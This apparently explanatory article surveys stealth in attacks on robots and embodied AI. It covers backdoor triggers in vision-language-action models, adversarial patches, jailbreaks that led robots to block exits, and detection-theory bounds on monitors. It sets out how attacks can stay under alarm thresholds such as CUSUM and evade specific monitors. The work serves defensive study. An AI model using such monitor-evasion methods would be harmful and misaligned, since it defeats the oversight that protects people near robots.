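# Stealth in attacks on robots and embodied AI: what it means and how it is tested

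## What it means for an attack on a robot to go unnoticed

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, through a body such as a robot arm or a vehicle. An attack on such a system is stealthy when the people or programs that could stop it do not notice it. Researchers use the word for quite different things, such as a signal that looks like an ordinary object, a tampered model that still passes its tests, altered training data that an inspector would accept, or a movement that resembles a clumsy mistake. A study that demonstrates one of these usually shows little about the others.

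### A robot arm, a bowl and a plate

In one task from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks used in much of this research, a robot arm is told to put a black bowl on a plate. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the arm by turning camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes the three parts of a VLA: an encoder that turns images into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into commands. For a typical arm, each command consists of seven numbers: three for the change of position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

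The model learns by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, developers record the camera images and movements, and training teaches the model to reproduce the recorded movement when given a similar image and instruction. OpenVLA, the open model that most published attacks target, learned from 970,000 recorded episodes, too many for one person to check by eye.

Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the model receives a new camera image. Chunks save computing time and make the motion smoother, but the robot cannot use new images to correct its arm while a chunk is running. *SILENT DRIFT* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an error of one millimetre per step, repeated over a chunk of fifty steps, puts the hand five centimetres off. That could be enough to miss the plate, even though no single step looked wrong.

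### Routes of attack

In a backdoor attack, someone trains hidden behaviour into the model, and it stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears, such as an object, a word or a robot arm's starting pose. The attacker usually tampers with the training data or is the company the robot's owner hired to do the training. The arm might handle bowls correctly for months, then put one in the wrong place when a red mug is near the plate.

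An attacker using adversarial inputs doesn't tamper with the model, but alters an image, a text or a sensor reading so that a sound model misbehaves, for example by placing a printed patch in the camera's view. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests both adversarial inputs and attacks that tamper with the model under one protocol, also separates untargeted attacks, which only make the task fail, from targeted ones, which make the robot carry out a sequence of actions the attacker chooses.

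In a malicious instruction attack, the attacker asks for something harmful, often in wording that gets past the model's refusals (a jailbreak). According to the survey by Li and colleagues, RoboPAIR, an automated method for writing such requests, succeeded in every attempt on three robot systems and got robots to block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people. Anyone who reads the instructions can spot the attack, unless the wording disguises the request.

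False sensor data comes from the robot's surroundings. In *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) class adversarial inputs as digital attacks and sensor spoofing as a physical attack, in which the attacker manipulates the signal that the sensor picks up. They give the example of forged GPS signals that divert a drone. The division is not strict, since a printed patch on a table is a physical object that serves as an adversarial input. In the bowl task, a spoofed depth sensor might report the plate ten centimetres to the left of its true position.

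An attacker who takes over a robot's software bypasses the model. A default password or an unencrypted connection gives the attacker control of the robot or its network. The attacker can then send commands directly to the arm, or copy the robot's camera feed without moving the arm.

### To whom, and when

Calling any of these attacks stealthy doesn't specify who fails to notice it, or when. Published definitions are incompatible. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which is about removing backdoors from robot policies, defines stealth as the backdoor lying dormant while accuracy on clean inputs stays high. *PNAct* (2025), which studies systems that learn by trial and error under safety limits, defines stealthiness as a yes-or-no property. It depends on how the rewards with and without the trigger compare, and on whether the system stays within its limits when the trigger is absent. Neither definition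 involves anyone watching the robot when the backdoor activates.

Other work implies a particular observer without naming one. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues want the trigger object to appear "naturally in the scene", which matters to a person in the room, and they keep the share of altered demonstrations small, which matters to someone who audits the data. They give stealth as the reason for both. *State Backdoor* (2026) argues that visible trigger objects limit stealth in real rooms, and uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger instead. These claims all concern input stealth, meaning that the trigger or altered input does not look out of place, and do not cover how the arm then moves.

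Six kinds of observer could catch an attack on the bowl task. The table uses the example of a backdoor, triggered by a red mug, that makes the bowl land beside the plate. A dash means the observer normally has no access at that stage, or nothing to see.

| Observer | Before activation | At the trigger | During the motion | At the outcome | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data auditor | Demonstrations with a mug in which the bowl misses the plate | – | – | – | The same demonstrations, on a second look |
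| Model tester | Lower success on ordinary tasks, or a miss if a test scene happens to contain the mug | – | – | – | Misses in repeat tests with the mug |
| Bystander | – | A mug that does not belong there | A swerve or a jerk | The bowl on the bare table | – |
| Operator | More failures than usual in routine work | A strange object on the camera feed | A path that calls for the stop button | A failed task | Failures that cluster around the mug |
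| Software monitor | – | An image unlike the usual ones | Unusual speed, acceleration or path | A failed check of the bowl's position | A statistical pattern in the logs |
| Later investigator | – | – | – | – | Video, logs, model and training data side by side |

A monitor here is any software that checks inputs, plans, movements or logs for signs of a fault or an attack. Like human observers, monitors differ in what they detect. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built robot backdoors that pass a check for suspicious inputs but fail a test that compares the overall distribution of the robot's actions. Whether these backdoors are stealthy therefore depends on which of the two monitors the owner has installed.

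The broadest evidence on this point comes from image classifiers. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets and looked for traces in the picture, the model's internal representation of it, and the model's parameters. Attacks that left little trace in one place often left a large one in another, and no family of attacks did best in all three. They reserve the term "latent stealthiness" for the ideal case, in which no relevant inspection could distinguish a backdoored system from a clean one. No finite set of tests can establish this. Researchers can measure the traces an attack leaves, and an attack that evades one defence may still leave traces. An attack on a robot can leave them in at least two more places, the movement of the robot's body and the state in which it leaves the room.

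The robot attack in *BadVLA* (2025) limits how much the trigger may change the camera image, but it also pushes the model's internal representations of triggered and clean images apart. A person near the robot might see very little when the trigger appears, while a program with access to the model's internals could find considerable evidence of the attack.

### Three patterns

Some attacks are overt, meaning that an onlooker can plainly see the effect as it happens, even if the cause was hidden until then. TabVLA, one of the backdoors that Li and colleagues re-test in *AttackVLA*, opens the gripper when the trigger appears, so an arm carrying a bowl would drop it. Their own attack makes a real arm do a different task, so that a robot told to put a blue cup on a plate throws fried chicken into a rubbish can.

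Another pattern is behavioural stealth, in which the robot's movements under attack look like its normal movements or its ordinary mistakes, and only the failed task is visible. In the "near-miss" that Xu and colleagues aim for, the arm approaches smoothly and lets go, but the bowl ends up beside the plate. This kind of stealth works better when the robot already makes frequent mistakes. In the tests in *BadVLA*, an untampered model called SpatialVLA completed only 70 to 80% of attempts at three simple tasks, so one more miss would hardly surprise its owner. Untampered OpenVLA models completed at least 95% of the LIBERO tasks in the same study, so a run of misses there would stand out. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a test of seven VLAs in deliberately varied scenes, where the average success rate on the easiest of four tasks was 12.4%. An attacker could hide almost any failure among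 that many ordinary ones. Behavioural stealth should become harder as robots become more reliable.

An attack may also leave no sign that an ordinary user would see. For example, a humanoid robot might put the bowl on the plate at the usual speed while covertly transmitting data, which only someone inspecting the network traffic would notice. Backdoor experiments that count a failed task as a successful attack cannot include attacks of this kind, because the bowl ends up in the wrong place in every attack they count as successful.

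An attack can go partly unnoticed. Syeda and Elmahallawy illustrate theirs with a small arm that sorts hazardous waste. Under the trigger, the arm approaches the object, swings away, then comes back and continues the task. A bystander could see the detour, but a supervisor who only checks the sorted waste might find nothing wrong. People can also notice a failure without suspecting an attack. Some adversarial images make an arm ignore its instructions and stand still. Everyone in the room can see that it has stopped, but they would naturally assume the software had crashed and restart it.

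### Rarity, success and persistence

Rarity is one of three other properties often mistaken for stealth. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) calls a backdoor "stealthy" if the robot performs normally without the trigger, and "difficult to detect" if the trigger is so unusual that normal operation and standard tests are unlikely to activate the backdoor. The paper's trigger is a particular sequence of the robot's own past movements, and it can make the robot stop dead or collide with something. A rare trigger gives people fewer chances to notice the attack, but it does not make a stop or collision any less visible when it happens.

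An attack can also go unnoticed because it does not work. In the study by Tajalli and colleagues, the trigger for one attack at a low level of data poisoning worked on only 0.26% of the images in one dataset. Finding few traces of that backdoor would not show that the attack was stealthy, since there was hardly a backdoor to find. Syeda and Elmahallawy could not get two earlier robot attacks to take hold reliably when they reproduced them, so they do not count the low detection scores as evasion.

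Resistance to removal is separate from going unnoticed. *BadVLA* includes tests in which the backdoor survives further training of the model, image compression and added noise. These tests don't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. An operator who has watched the arm miss the plate ten times in a row knows that something is wrong, whether or not retraining would fix it. A routine update could also remove a backdoor that nobody had suspected.

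### Scoring an attack

Suppose a laboratory tests an untampered model and a backdoored one on the bowl task, running each model 100 times without the red mug and 100 times with it. The untampered model succeeds 96 times without the mug and 95 with it. The backdoored model succeeds 94 times without the mug and 8 with it.

The clean success rate is the share of tasks that the compromised model completes when no trigger is present, which is 94% here. This rate is relevant to what someone testing the model would see, and a difference of two tasks in a hundred between the two models could easily be due to chance.

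The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attack achieves its aim, and it depends on who defines that aim. Suppose the attacker wanted the bowl in the sink, and the bowl ended up there in 40 of the 92 failures with the mug present.

| What counts as success | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Any failed task (Li and colleagues, for untargeted attacks in *AttackVLA*) | 1 − 0.08 | 92% |
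| The drop relative to the model's own clean success rate (Xu and colleagues) | (0.94 − 0.08) / 0.94 | 91.5% |
| The drop relative to an untampered model, marked down for lost clean performance (*BadVLA*) | (1 − 0.08/0.95) × (0.94/0.96) | 89.7% |
| Only the outcome that the attacker chose | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The last row makes the largest difference, and the same gap appears in published results. On the three models in *AttackVLA*, BadVLA averages above 98% when any failure counts, while the attack that Li and colleagues designed to produce a specified sequence of actions averages 58.4%. Syeda and Elmahallawy base their main figure on the model's responses to 100 moments sampled from recorded episodes, not on whole tasks. Under the first definition, even the untampered robot in the example would have an ASR of 5% with the mug on the table.

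Neither rate measures whether anyone noticed the attack. To measure that, researchers need an observer or a monitor to judge attacked and normal episodes without knowing which is which, and they need to report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If a monitor flags 60 of the 100 runs with the mug and 5 of the 100 without it, its detection rate is 60% and its false alarm rate, the share of normal episodes it wrongly flags, is 5%. If it had also flagged 60 of the normal runs, the 60% detection rate would be no evidence that it could tell attacked runs from normal ones.

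Even a false alarm rate of 5% can be too high when the trigger is rare. Suppose the mug appears in one of every thousand runs. Over 10,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks and flag about 500 of the 9,990 normal runs. The operator would have to investigate about 84 alarms for each attack the monitor catches.

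## Theory: the limits of detecting an attack from what is observed

The statistical difference between the records of normal and attacked runs limits how well any monitor that relies on those records can detect an attack. If a monitor flags 60 of 100 attacked runs and 5 of 100 normal ones, we can use this limit to tell whether it is badly designed or close to the best possible with the same data. Control engineers developed much of this theory for systems such as power grids and water plants, and other researchers have since applied it to software agents that learn by trial and error.

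### Two hypotheses and two errors

A monitor uses a record of what the robot's sensors reported and which commands the robot issued to decide between two hypotheses, that the robot is working normally or that someone is attacking it. It raises a false alarm on a normal record with probability α and misses an attack with probability β. Never raising an alarm would make α zero and always raising one would make β zero, but it is difficult to keep both low.

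How low they can go depends on how much normal and attacked records overlap. Let P(y) be the probability of a record y when the robot works normally, and Q(y) its probability under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible records. The logarithm is positive for a record that is more likely under attack and negative for one that is more likely in normal operation. The divergence is therefore the average strength of the evidence for an attack in a record that an attacked robot produces. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero only if attacked and normal records have exactly the same probabilities, and it is infinite if an attacked robot can produce a record that a normal one never would.

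A monitor boils each record down to one answer, alarm or no alarm, and this step cannot create a difference that was missing from the records. For any monitor, then,

(1 − β) · ln( (1 − β) / α ) + β · ln( β / (1 − α) ) ≤ D(Q‖P)

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the monitor's answers under attack and its answers in normal operation. For the monitor that catches 60% of attacks with 5% false alarms, it is 1.14 nats. If the divergence between the records themselves were only 1.2 nats, replacing that monitor would improve detection very little.

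When the divergence is zero, a monitor raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack, so its error rates α and β add up to one. A coin toss gives the same total, with each error rate at 50%, so no test of those records beats guessing.

### How evidence builds up

When both errors are 5%, the left-hand side of the bound is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65 nats. If an attack adds 0.1 nat of divergence per episode, no test can push both errors below about 39% from a single episode. The divergences of independent episodes add up, so a test needs at least 27 episodes (2.7 nats) to bring both errors down to 5%, and at least 46 to bring them down to 1%.

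These are minimum numbers, and even the best possible test may need more. For example, the spot where the arm puts the bowl on the plate might vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. An attack that shifts the average by about 4.5 millimetres would then add 0.1 nat per run, because the divergence between two such curves is the squared shift divided by twice the squared standard deviation. The best test averages the landing spots and needs about 55 runs to reach errors of 5%. With a more precise arm that had a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, the same shift would be detectable after 3 runs.

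Because the shift is squared in that formula, halving it cuts the evidence per run to a quarter. The observer then needs four times as many runs, and the total displacement over those runs doubles. An attacker who accepts less harm per run can therefore do more harm in total before anyone could be sure of the attack. This matters if the harm from small errors accumulates, as with wear or wasted material, but much less if the attacker needs the bowl to miss the plate on a particular run.

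All of this assumes the attack is active in every episode. If the trigger appears in only one episode in a thousand, the average evidence falls to 0.0001 nat per episode and the minimum rises to 26,500 episodes. A tester who suspects that the red mug is the trigger can put it on the table in every episode, which brings the minimum back to 27.

### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) builds attacks around this limit. The attacker changes what an agent observes during a task. Earlier attacks of this kind restrict how far each observation may stray from the truth, but successive observations then become inconsistent with each other. In one example, a cart that should roll smoothly appears to jump sideways. An illusory attack must keep the whole sequence plausible, so it lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping the KL divergence between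 attacked and unattacked sequences at or below a chosen threshold, ε. In a "perfect" illusory attack, the divergence is zero although the real events differ, so even unlimited observations of this kind would not expose it.

A one-step example shows how avoiding detection can limit the damage an attacker does. The world has two possible states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the victim observes the state, takes one action, and earns an average return of 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0. However, the rarer state then appears in two thirds of episodes, which someone keeping count would eventually notice. To preserve the normal frequencies, the attacker can misreport the rarer state every time but the more common one only half the time. The victim then observes the true state in a third of episodes, and its average return is 1/6.

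Franzmeyer and colleagues give the returns of 1, 0 and 1/6. The other figures below, including those in the row for a partly concealed attack, follow from the probabilities and the bound.

| Attack | How often the rarer state appears | Victim's return | Divergence per episode | Fewest episodes for errors of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 | – | – |
| Perfectly concealed | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | No number is enough |
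| Partly concealed | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.06 nat | 45 |
| Always misreports | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 nat | 12 |

This attacker gives up only a sixth of the possible damage to stay fully concealed. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for at most ten episodes can do all of the damage, because even constant misreporting leaves too little evidence in that time for a detector to achieve error rates of 5%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks against an automated detector in four simulated tasks, in addition to a small trial with human observers. The victims had to swing a pendulum upright, balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), run on two legs (HalfCheetah) or hop on one (Hopper). The detector learned from unattacked episodes, gave each moment an anomaly score, and kept a running total of the scores. The researchers set it to flag about 3% of normal episodes. They compared their attacks with SA-MDP,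 an established attack that learns to lower the victim's reward without regard to detection. Each cell in the table gives the share of episodes that the detector flagged, followed by the victim's average reward. A higher reward means the victim did better.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
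| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

Concealment reduces an attack's damage more in some tasks than in others. The ε-illusory attack does almost as much damage as SA-MDP in CartPole and about two thirds as much in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, the perfect illusory attack does only a sixth as much damage as SA-MDP. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the hopper moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

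The size of the change poorly predicts whether the detector will flag an attack. The SA-MDP and ε-illusory attacks in the table had the same limit on the size of the change. The perfect attacks had a limit five times as high, yet the detector flagged them no more often than normal episodes. When Franzmeyer and colleagues cut SA-MDP's limit to a quarter, the detector still flagged between 76% and 100% of its episodes. Under that tighter limit, another established attack on CartPole did little harm, leaving the victim with 485 of its 500 points, but the detector flagged 87% of the episodes.

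Franzmeyer and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying an attack's damage by the share of episodes that escape detection. The older attacks score close to zero, and the ε-illusory ones score highest. The calculation treats all the damage in a flagged episode as prevented, which would be true only if the alarm came early and someone acted on it.

The ε-illusory results also don't show how much divergence those attacks leave. KL divergence is hard to estimate from samples, and the error grows with the number of quantities in each observation, so the attacks were trained instead on the average squared gap between the observation shown to the victim and the one that physics predicts. The 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah suggests that some divergence remains, because the detector would raise about 31 alarms in 1,000 normal episodes and none in 1,000 attacked ones. An owner who investigated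 the lack of alarms could, in principle, catch the attack.

Perfect illusory attacks exist only for some tasks. The four test tasks allow them because their starting positions are symmetric, so a pole leaning left is as likely as one leaning right. The victim steers an imaginary pole that obeys the laws of physics while the real one falls over.

### Staying under the alarm threshold

Control engineers had been working on a more practical version of the problem. Many industrial monitors contain a model of the machine that predicts the next sensor reading from past readings and commands. The monitor sounds an alarm if the difference between the predicted and actual readings, called the residual, crosses a threshold. An attack is stealthy in this sense if it never sets off the alarm, even if another test of the same readings would detect it.

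In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold. Such an attacker adapts to any setting and is never caught, so the detection rate is zero by definition and cannot be used to compare monitors. They instead measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time, and weigh this against the average time between false alarms. They prefer that time to a false alarm rate because it is more informative to an operator. For example, a monitor that checks a robot ten times a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

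Most of the earlier work that they reviewed used a stateless test, which looks at each residual separately. A stateful test also remembers earlier ones. In the common version, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), the monitor updates a running total S at every step:

S(next) = max( 0, S + |residual| − δ )

Here δ is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the alarm sounds when S passes the threshold. An attacker facing a stateless test can keep each residual just below the threshold for as long as the attack lasts. Against CUSUM, the attacker can raise S to the threshold once, and after that the residuals can average no more than δ. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore allows a slightly larger residual at every step under the stateless test, but only a one-time increase under CUSUM.

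Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a controller keeps the water's pH near neutral by switching an acid pump on and off, and water with a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. Both tests easily caught an attack that made no attempt to evade the monitor, in which a false sensor reading kept the pump running. The stateful test also caught one in which the pump kept running after the order to stop but reported that it was off. An attacker who adapted to the monitor could eventually push the pH below 5 unnoticed, whichever of three models the monitor used. This took over 5 minutes with the most detailed model and less than 3 minutes with the other two.

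In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the engineers set the threshold so low that false alarms became frequent. The stateful test prevented spills while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That figure is rough because the plant ran without attacks for only eight hours, enough for about three false alarms.

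The running total is a practical way to use the accumulating evidence described earlier, and it would suit a robot whose arm drifts a little further at each step. How well it works depends on the model of normal movement. A water tank's level can be calculated from the volume flowing in and out, but a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects is harder to predict, so the engineer would have to allow for more ordinary error.

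### Small changes and late alarms

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, criticise calling an attack stealthy because its changes are small. They study an attacker who alters the commands sent to a machine, while the machine's owner sees the resulting states but not the altered commands. Judging stealth by the size of the alteration assumes the owner can compare the altered signal with the original, which may not be possible. It also ignores how the machine responds, since a small alteration can produce a movement that would almost never happen without an attack. The same objection applies to BadVLA's limit on changes to the camera image.

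Russo and Proutiere measure stealth by the information rate I, the average KL divergence that the attack adds per time step. If false alarms must be at least T steps apart on average, the best monitor's worst-case detection delay is about ln(T)/I steps when T is large. With false alarms 10,000 steps apart, the delay is about 92 steps for an attack that adds 0.1 nat per step and about 920 steps for one that adds 0.01 nat. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the 92-step delay only to about 115 steps, so the delay depends far more on the attack's information rate than on how rare false alarms must be.

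They tested this in a simulated warehouse where an attacker can alter stock orders. One attack kept every altered order within a fixed distance of the original, and another kept the information rate low. Both reduced performance by a similar amount, but the low-information attack took roughly three times as long to detect. The detector knew the statistics of both normal operation and the attack, so a weak detector does not explain the longer delay.

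Russo and Proutiere also simulated a simple system with random disturbances, varying how much weight the attacker gave to damage. More damage always came with a higher information rate, and beyond a certain weight no stealthy attack existed, because the system became unstable. Attacks with a random element did better than fixed ones. The system's disturbances determined how much damage an attacker could attempt, as the scatter of the bowl's landing spots did in the earlier example.

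Control theorists disagree about whether an attack is stealthy if it gives a monitor only a little information per step. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017), an attack is ε-stealthy if its long-run average divergence per step is at most ε. The total divergence can still grow without limit, and if it does, a monitor that runs long enough will catch the attack. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) proposes a stricter definition, under which no detector can get the sum of its false alarm and miss rates below 1 − ε, however long the attack lasts. The detection rate then never exceeds the false alarm rate by more than ε. With an ε of 0.05, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would catch at most 10% of attacks.

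An attack that meets the stricter definition can still do harm. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) calls a system "perfectly attackable" if an attacker can push it arbitrarily far off course while staying hidden in this sense. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) extends the idea to machines that steer by camera. The appropriate definition depends on how long the attack needs to last. An attack that spoils one delivery can stay hidden despite a high information rate because it lasts only a few seconds, but one meant to wear out a factory robot over several months needs a much lower rate.

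### What the observer knows

The limits in this theory apply to an ideal observer who knows exactly how likely every record is, both normally and under attack. If an attack is hidden from that observer, it is hidden from any real monitor with the same data. But a real monitor may also miss an attack with a large divergence, because it has to learn what is normal from a limited number of examples and usually has no examples of the attack. It can also mistake a harmless change for an attack, for example when someone moves the robot to a brighter room and its records stop resembling the old ones.

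The problem is harder for a VLA, because one camera image contains more than a hundred thousand numbers and nobody can write down the probability of every possible sequence of images. The tasks used by Franzmeyer and colleagues have at most 17 numbers per observation, and they still avoided estimating the divergence directly. Evidence about VLAs therefore has to come from testing particular monitors.

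The attackers in these studies are idealised too. Those in *Illusory Attacks* know the physics of the task and control what the victim observes, and those in the water plant study know the alarm threshold. Attackers who know less would probably leave more traces or do less damage.

"Undetectable" also means undetectable only in the records that the analysis includes. In CartPole, the victim earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. The perfect illusory attack leaves it with about 30 points out of 500, which means the pole falls almost at once. In the terms used for robots, this attack is overt to a bystander, who would see the pole fall, but perfectly stealthy to a monitor that receives only the altered readings.

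### A second, independent sensor

Adding a sensor can never reduce the divergence between normal and attacked records, and it can raise it from zero. In the one-step example, the perfectly concealed attack preserves how often each state appears. The owner could install a second sensor that the attacker cannot alter and that reports the true state correctly 90% of the time. The attack can't be detected from this sensor's readings alone, because it doesn't change how often the two states really occur. But the sensors normally disagree in 10% of episodes, and under attack they disagree in more than 60%. The divergence for the joint record is 0.93 nat per episode, so the minimum number of episodes needed for errors of 5% is three, whereas no number was enough with the first sensor alone.

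The second sensor must be beyond the attacker's reach. Another camera on the same compromised computer may add nothing, because the attacker can make the two images agree. Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did to sabotage industrial machines, works only on the channels the attacker controls. With a robot arm, a pressure sensor in the table, wired to a separate computer, could detect that the bowl had landed in the wrong place, whatever the camera showed.

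The sensor must also measure something that the attack affects. A thermometer, for example, would not detect a misplaced bowl. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such protected channels in CartPole by giving the victim a reading of either the cart or the pole that the attacker could not alter, and training the victim alongside the attacker. The victims learned to use the protected reading to resist the attack, and a reading of the pole helped them more than one of the cart.

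## Experiments on triggers and inputs that look ordinary

Experiments on VLAs usually examine much less of the record than the theory does. Researchers build an attack whose cause looks ordinary, such as a toy block or a misspelled instruction. They measure how often the attack works and argue that nobody would notice the cause. This argument is about input stealth, not about the movement that follows.

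Some of the inputs differ from a normal scene much more than others. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pastes a conspicuous patch into the camera image. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses objects such as a blue block as triggers, and *State Backdoor* uses the arm's starting pose. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues) makes small changes to the wording of the instruction. Arab48 reports in *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) that four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design put printed signs in front of a robot arm's camera.

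| Input | Robot and models | Tasks and trials | Results | Basis for a claim of stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, Fu and colleagues | Simulated arm; three VLAs in four versions each | LIBERO; 500 episodes per version | Average failure rate rises from 13% to 62% on the eleven versions not used to make the patch | None |
| Everyday objects, Wang and colleagues | Physical UR3e arm; four vision models | 18 instructions, three runs | Average clean success 50–59%; average ASR 17–56% | The authors' judgement that the objects are common |
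| Starting pose, *State Backdoor* | Physical SO-101 arm; five robot models | Five tasks, 100 trials each | Clean success 78.6–97.1%; ASR 89.5–98.3% | Size of the change in pose, and example pictures |
| Altered wording, Wu and colleagues | Simulated arm; six VLAs | LIBERO | Task success falls by 20.6% | Number of edits |
| Printed signs, Singapore study | Physical arm with a camera; three vision-language models | 5,670 trials | High success for some signs, with differences between models | The signs are legible to anyone nearby |

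Fu and colleagues and *State Backdoor* count any failed task as a successful attack, while Wang and colleagues, in *TrojanRobot*, count an attack as successful only if the robot performs the action the attacker chose. An attack success rate of 56% in *TrojanRobot* may therefore reflect more control over the robot than 98% in *State Backdoor*.

### Slight changes and natural objects

People can overlook an input because they cannot see that anything has changed, or because they see the change and think it normal. Researchers call both stealth, but these are separate claims.

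Suppose a robot's camera image is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 values in total. Each value is between 0 and 255. One attacker raises or lowers every value by 4. Another puts a mug on the table. The mug covers 3% of the image and changes each value there by 80.

| Measure of the change | Slight noise everywhere | Mug on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image affected | 100% | 3% |
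| Largest change to any number | 4 | 80 |
| Overall change (square root of the summed squares) | about 1,550 | about 5,380 |

The mug changes the image twenty times as much by one measure and more than three times as much by another, yet most people would think nothing of seeing a mug. A limit on pixel changes would rule out the mug, so we can't use such a limit to judge which objects look natural. BadVLA's limit on changes to the camera image is evidence only about whether people could see a difference.

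The two claims also need different tests. Researchers can test whether noise is visible by showing people the original and altered images and asking which is which, and the result hardly depends on what the robot is for. When they test whether a mug looks out of place, they have to specify the room, because a mug that belongs in a kitchen would attract attention on a circuit-board assembly line.

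The attacks also require different access. To alter every pixel by a precise amount, an attacker normally has to reach the image data between the camera and the model. People in the room would not see the change, but a program would detect it immediately by comparing the image with an unaltered copy. An attacker who uses a mug only has to enter the room, and comparing copies would not reveal the attack because the mug would appear in both.

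The patch in VLA-Hijack is visible and does not look natural. Fu and colleagues contrast such visible patterns with attacks that spread imperceptible noise over the whole image. Their patch covers 5% of the image, which would be a square of about 50 by 50 pixels in the example above. They argue that a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The patch weakens the model's response to the real arm and makes it treat the patch as the arm, so it plans each movement from the wrong place. The finished patches show recognisable joints, metallic surfaces and grippers.

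The patch raised the failure rate from 16% to 100% on the version of OpenVLA that Fu and colleagues used to make it. The other three OpenVLA versions also failed almost every time. The patch had much less effect on CronusVLA, a different model, which failed 12 to 28% of the time with the patch and 4 to 14% without it.

Fu and colleagues also tried a patch of random noise to measure how much of the damage comes simply from covering part of the scene. It raised the average failure rate on the eleven other versions only from 13% to 15%, so most of the damage from the original patch comes from its pattern. The original attack's strong results show what an attacker can achieve with a visible patch and no attempt to hide it, and stealthier inputs should be judged against them.

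### Everyday objects on a physical arm

TrojanRobot attacks a robot that uses separate components instead of a VLA. A language model breaks the instruction into steps, a vision model finds the objects in the camera image, and a program moves the arm. The attacker adds a model that changes the objects' names before the vision model looks for them, but only when the trigger is in view. Wang and colleagues assume that the robot's owner has outsourced the system to an untrusted provider, who can slip in the extra model.

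The triggers are a yellow CD, a blue block and a textured pen. One version of the attack swaps the objects in the instruction, so the robot handles them in the wrong order. Another makes the robot leave everything where it is. The most dangerous version substitutes the attacker's chosen target, and could turn an order to move a knife to the fruit into an order to move it to a person.

The table below gives results for the physical arm with each of the four vision models. Each cell covers 54 attempts. The last column is an average over four other robot systems in simulators.

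| Measure | OWLv2 | Qwen-vl-max | MiniGPT-v2 | Qwen-vl-max-latest | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a backdoor | 35% | 89% | 31% | 80% | 82% |
| ASR, objects swapped | 17% | 50% | 24% | 48% | 86% |
| ASR, nothing moves | 33% | 72% | 43% | 74% | 86% |
| ASR, attacker's target | 19% | 83% | 0% | 76% | 90% |

On the physical arm, the attack's success depends heavily on how well the robot works. A vision model that can't find the fruit probably can't find the attacker's target either, and with MiniGPT-v2 the robot never carried out the substituted order. With the same model, the "nothing moves" attack succeeds more often than the robot's normal tasks, perhaps because a robot that fails to find anything also leaves everything in place. The attack succeeds much more often in simulation, but the simulator tests use different robot systems, so physical conditions alone don't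 explain the gap.

The evidence for stealth is weaker. Wang and colleagues show photographs of the arm with the trigger objects nearby, and say these items are common and would not raise suspicion. This is plausible for a blue block on a table of toys, but less so for a yellow CD next to an industrial arm, since few people still keep CDs where they work.

### What the marks for stealth mean

Wang and colleagues compare TrojanRobot with seven earlier attacks in a table. They mark only TrojanRobot as fully meeting the condition they call "Physical-world Stealthiness".

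Their discussion of the earlier attacks gives different kinds of reasons for the empty circles. They say that jailbreaks use abnormal prompts and are easy to detect, which is a claim about what someone reading the instructions would notice. They describe attacks with adversarial inputs as mainly digital. They object to the two earlier backdoors partly because nobody had activated them outside a simulator.

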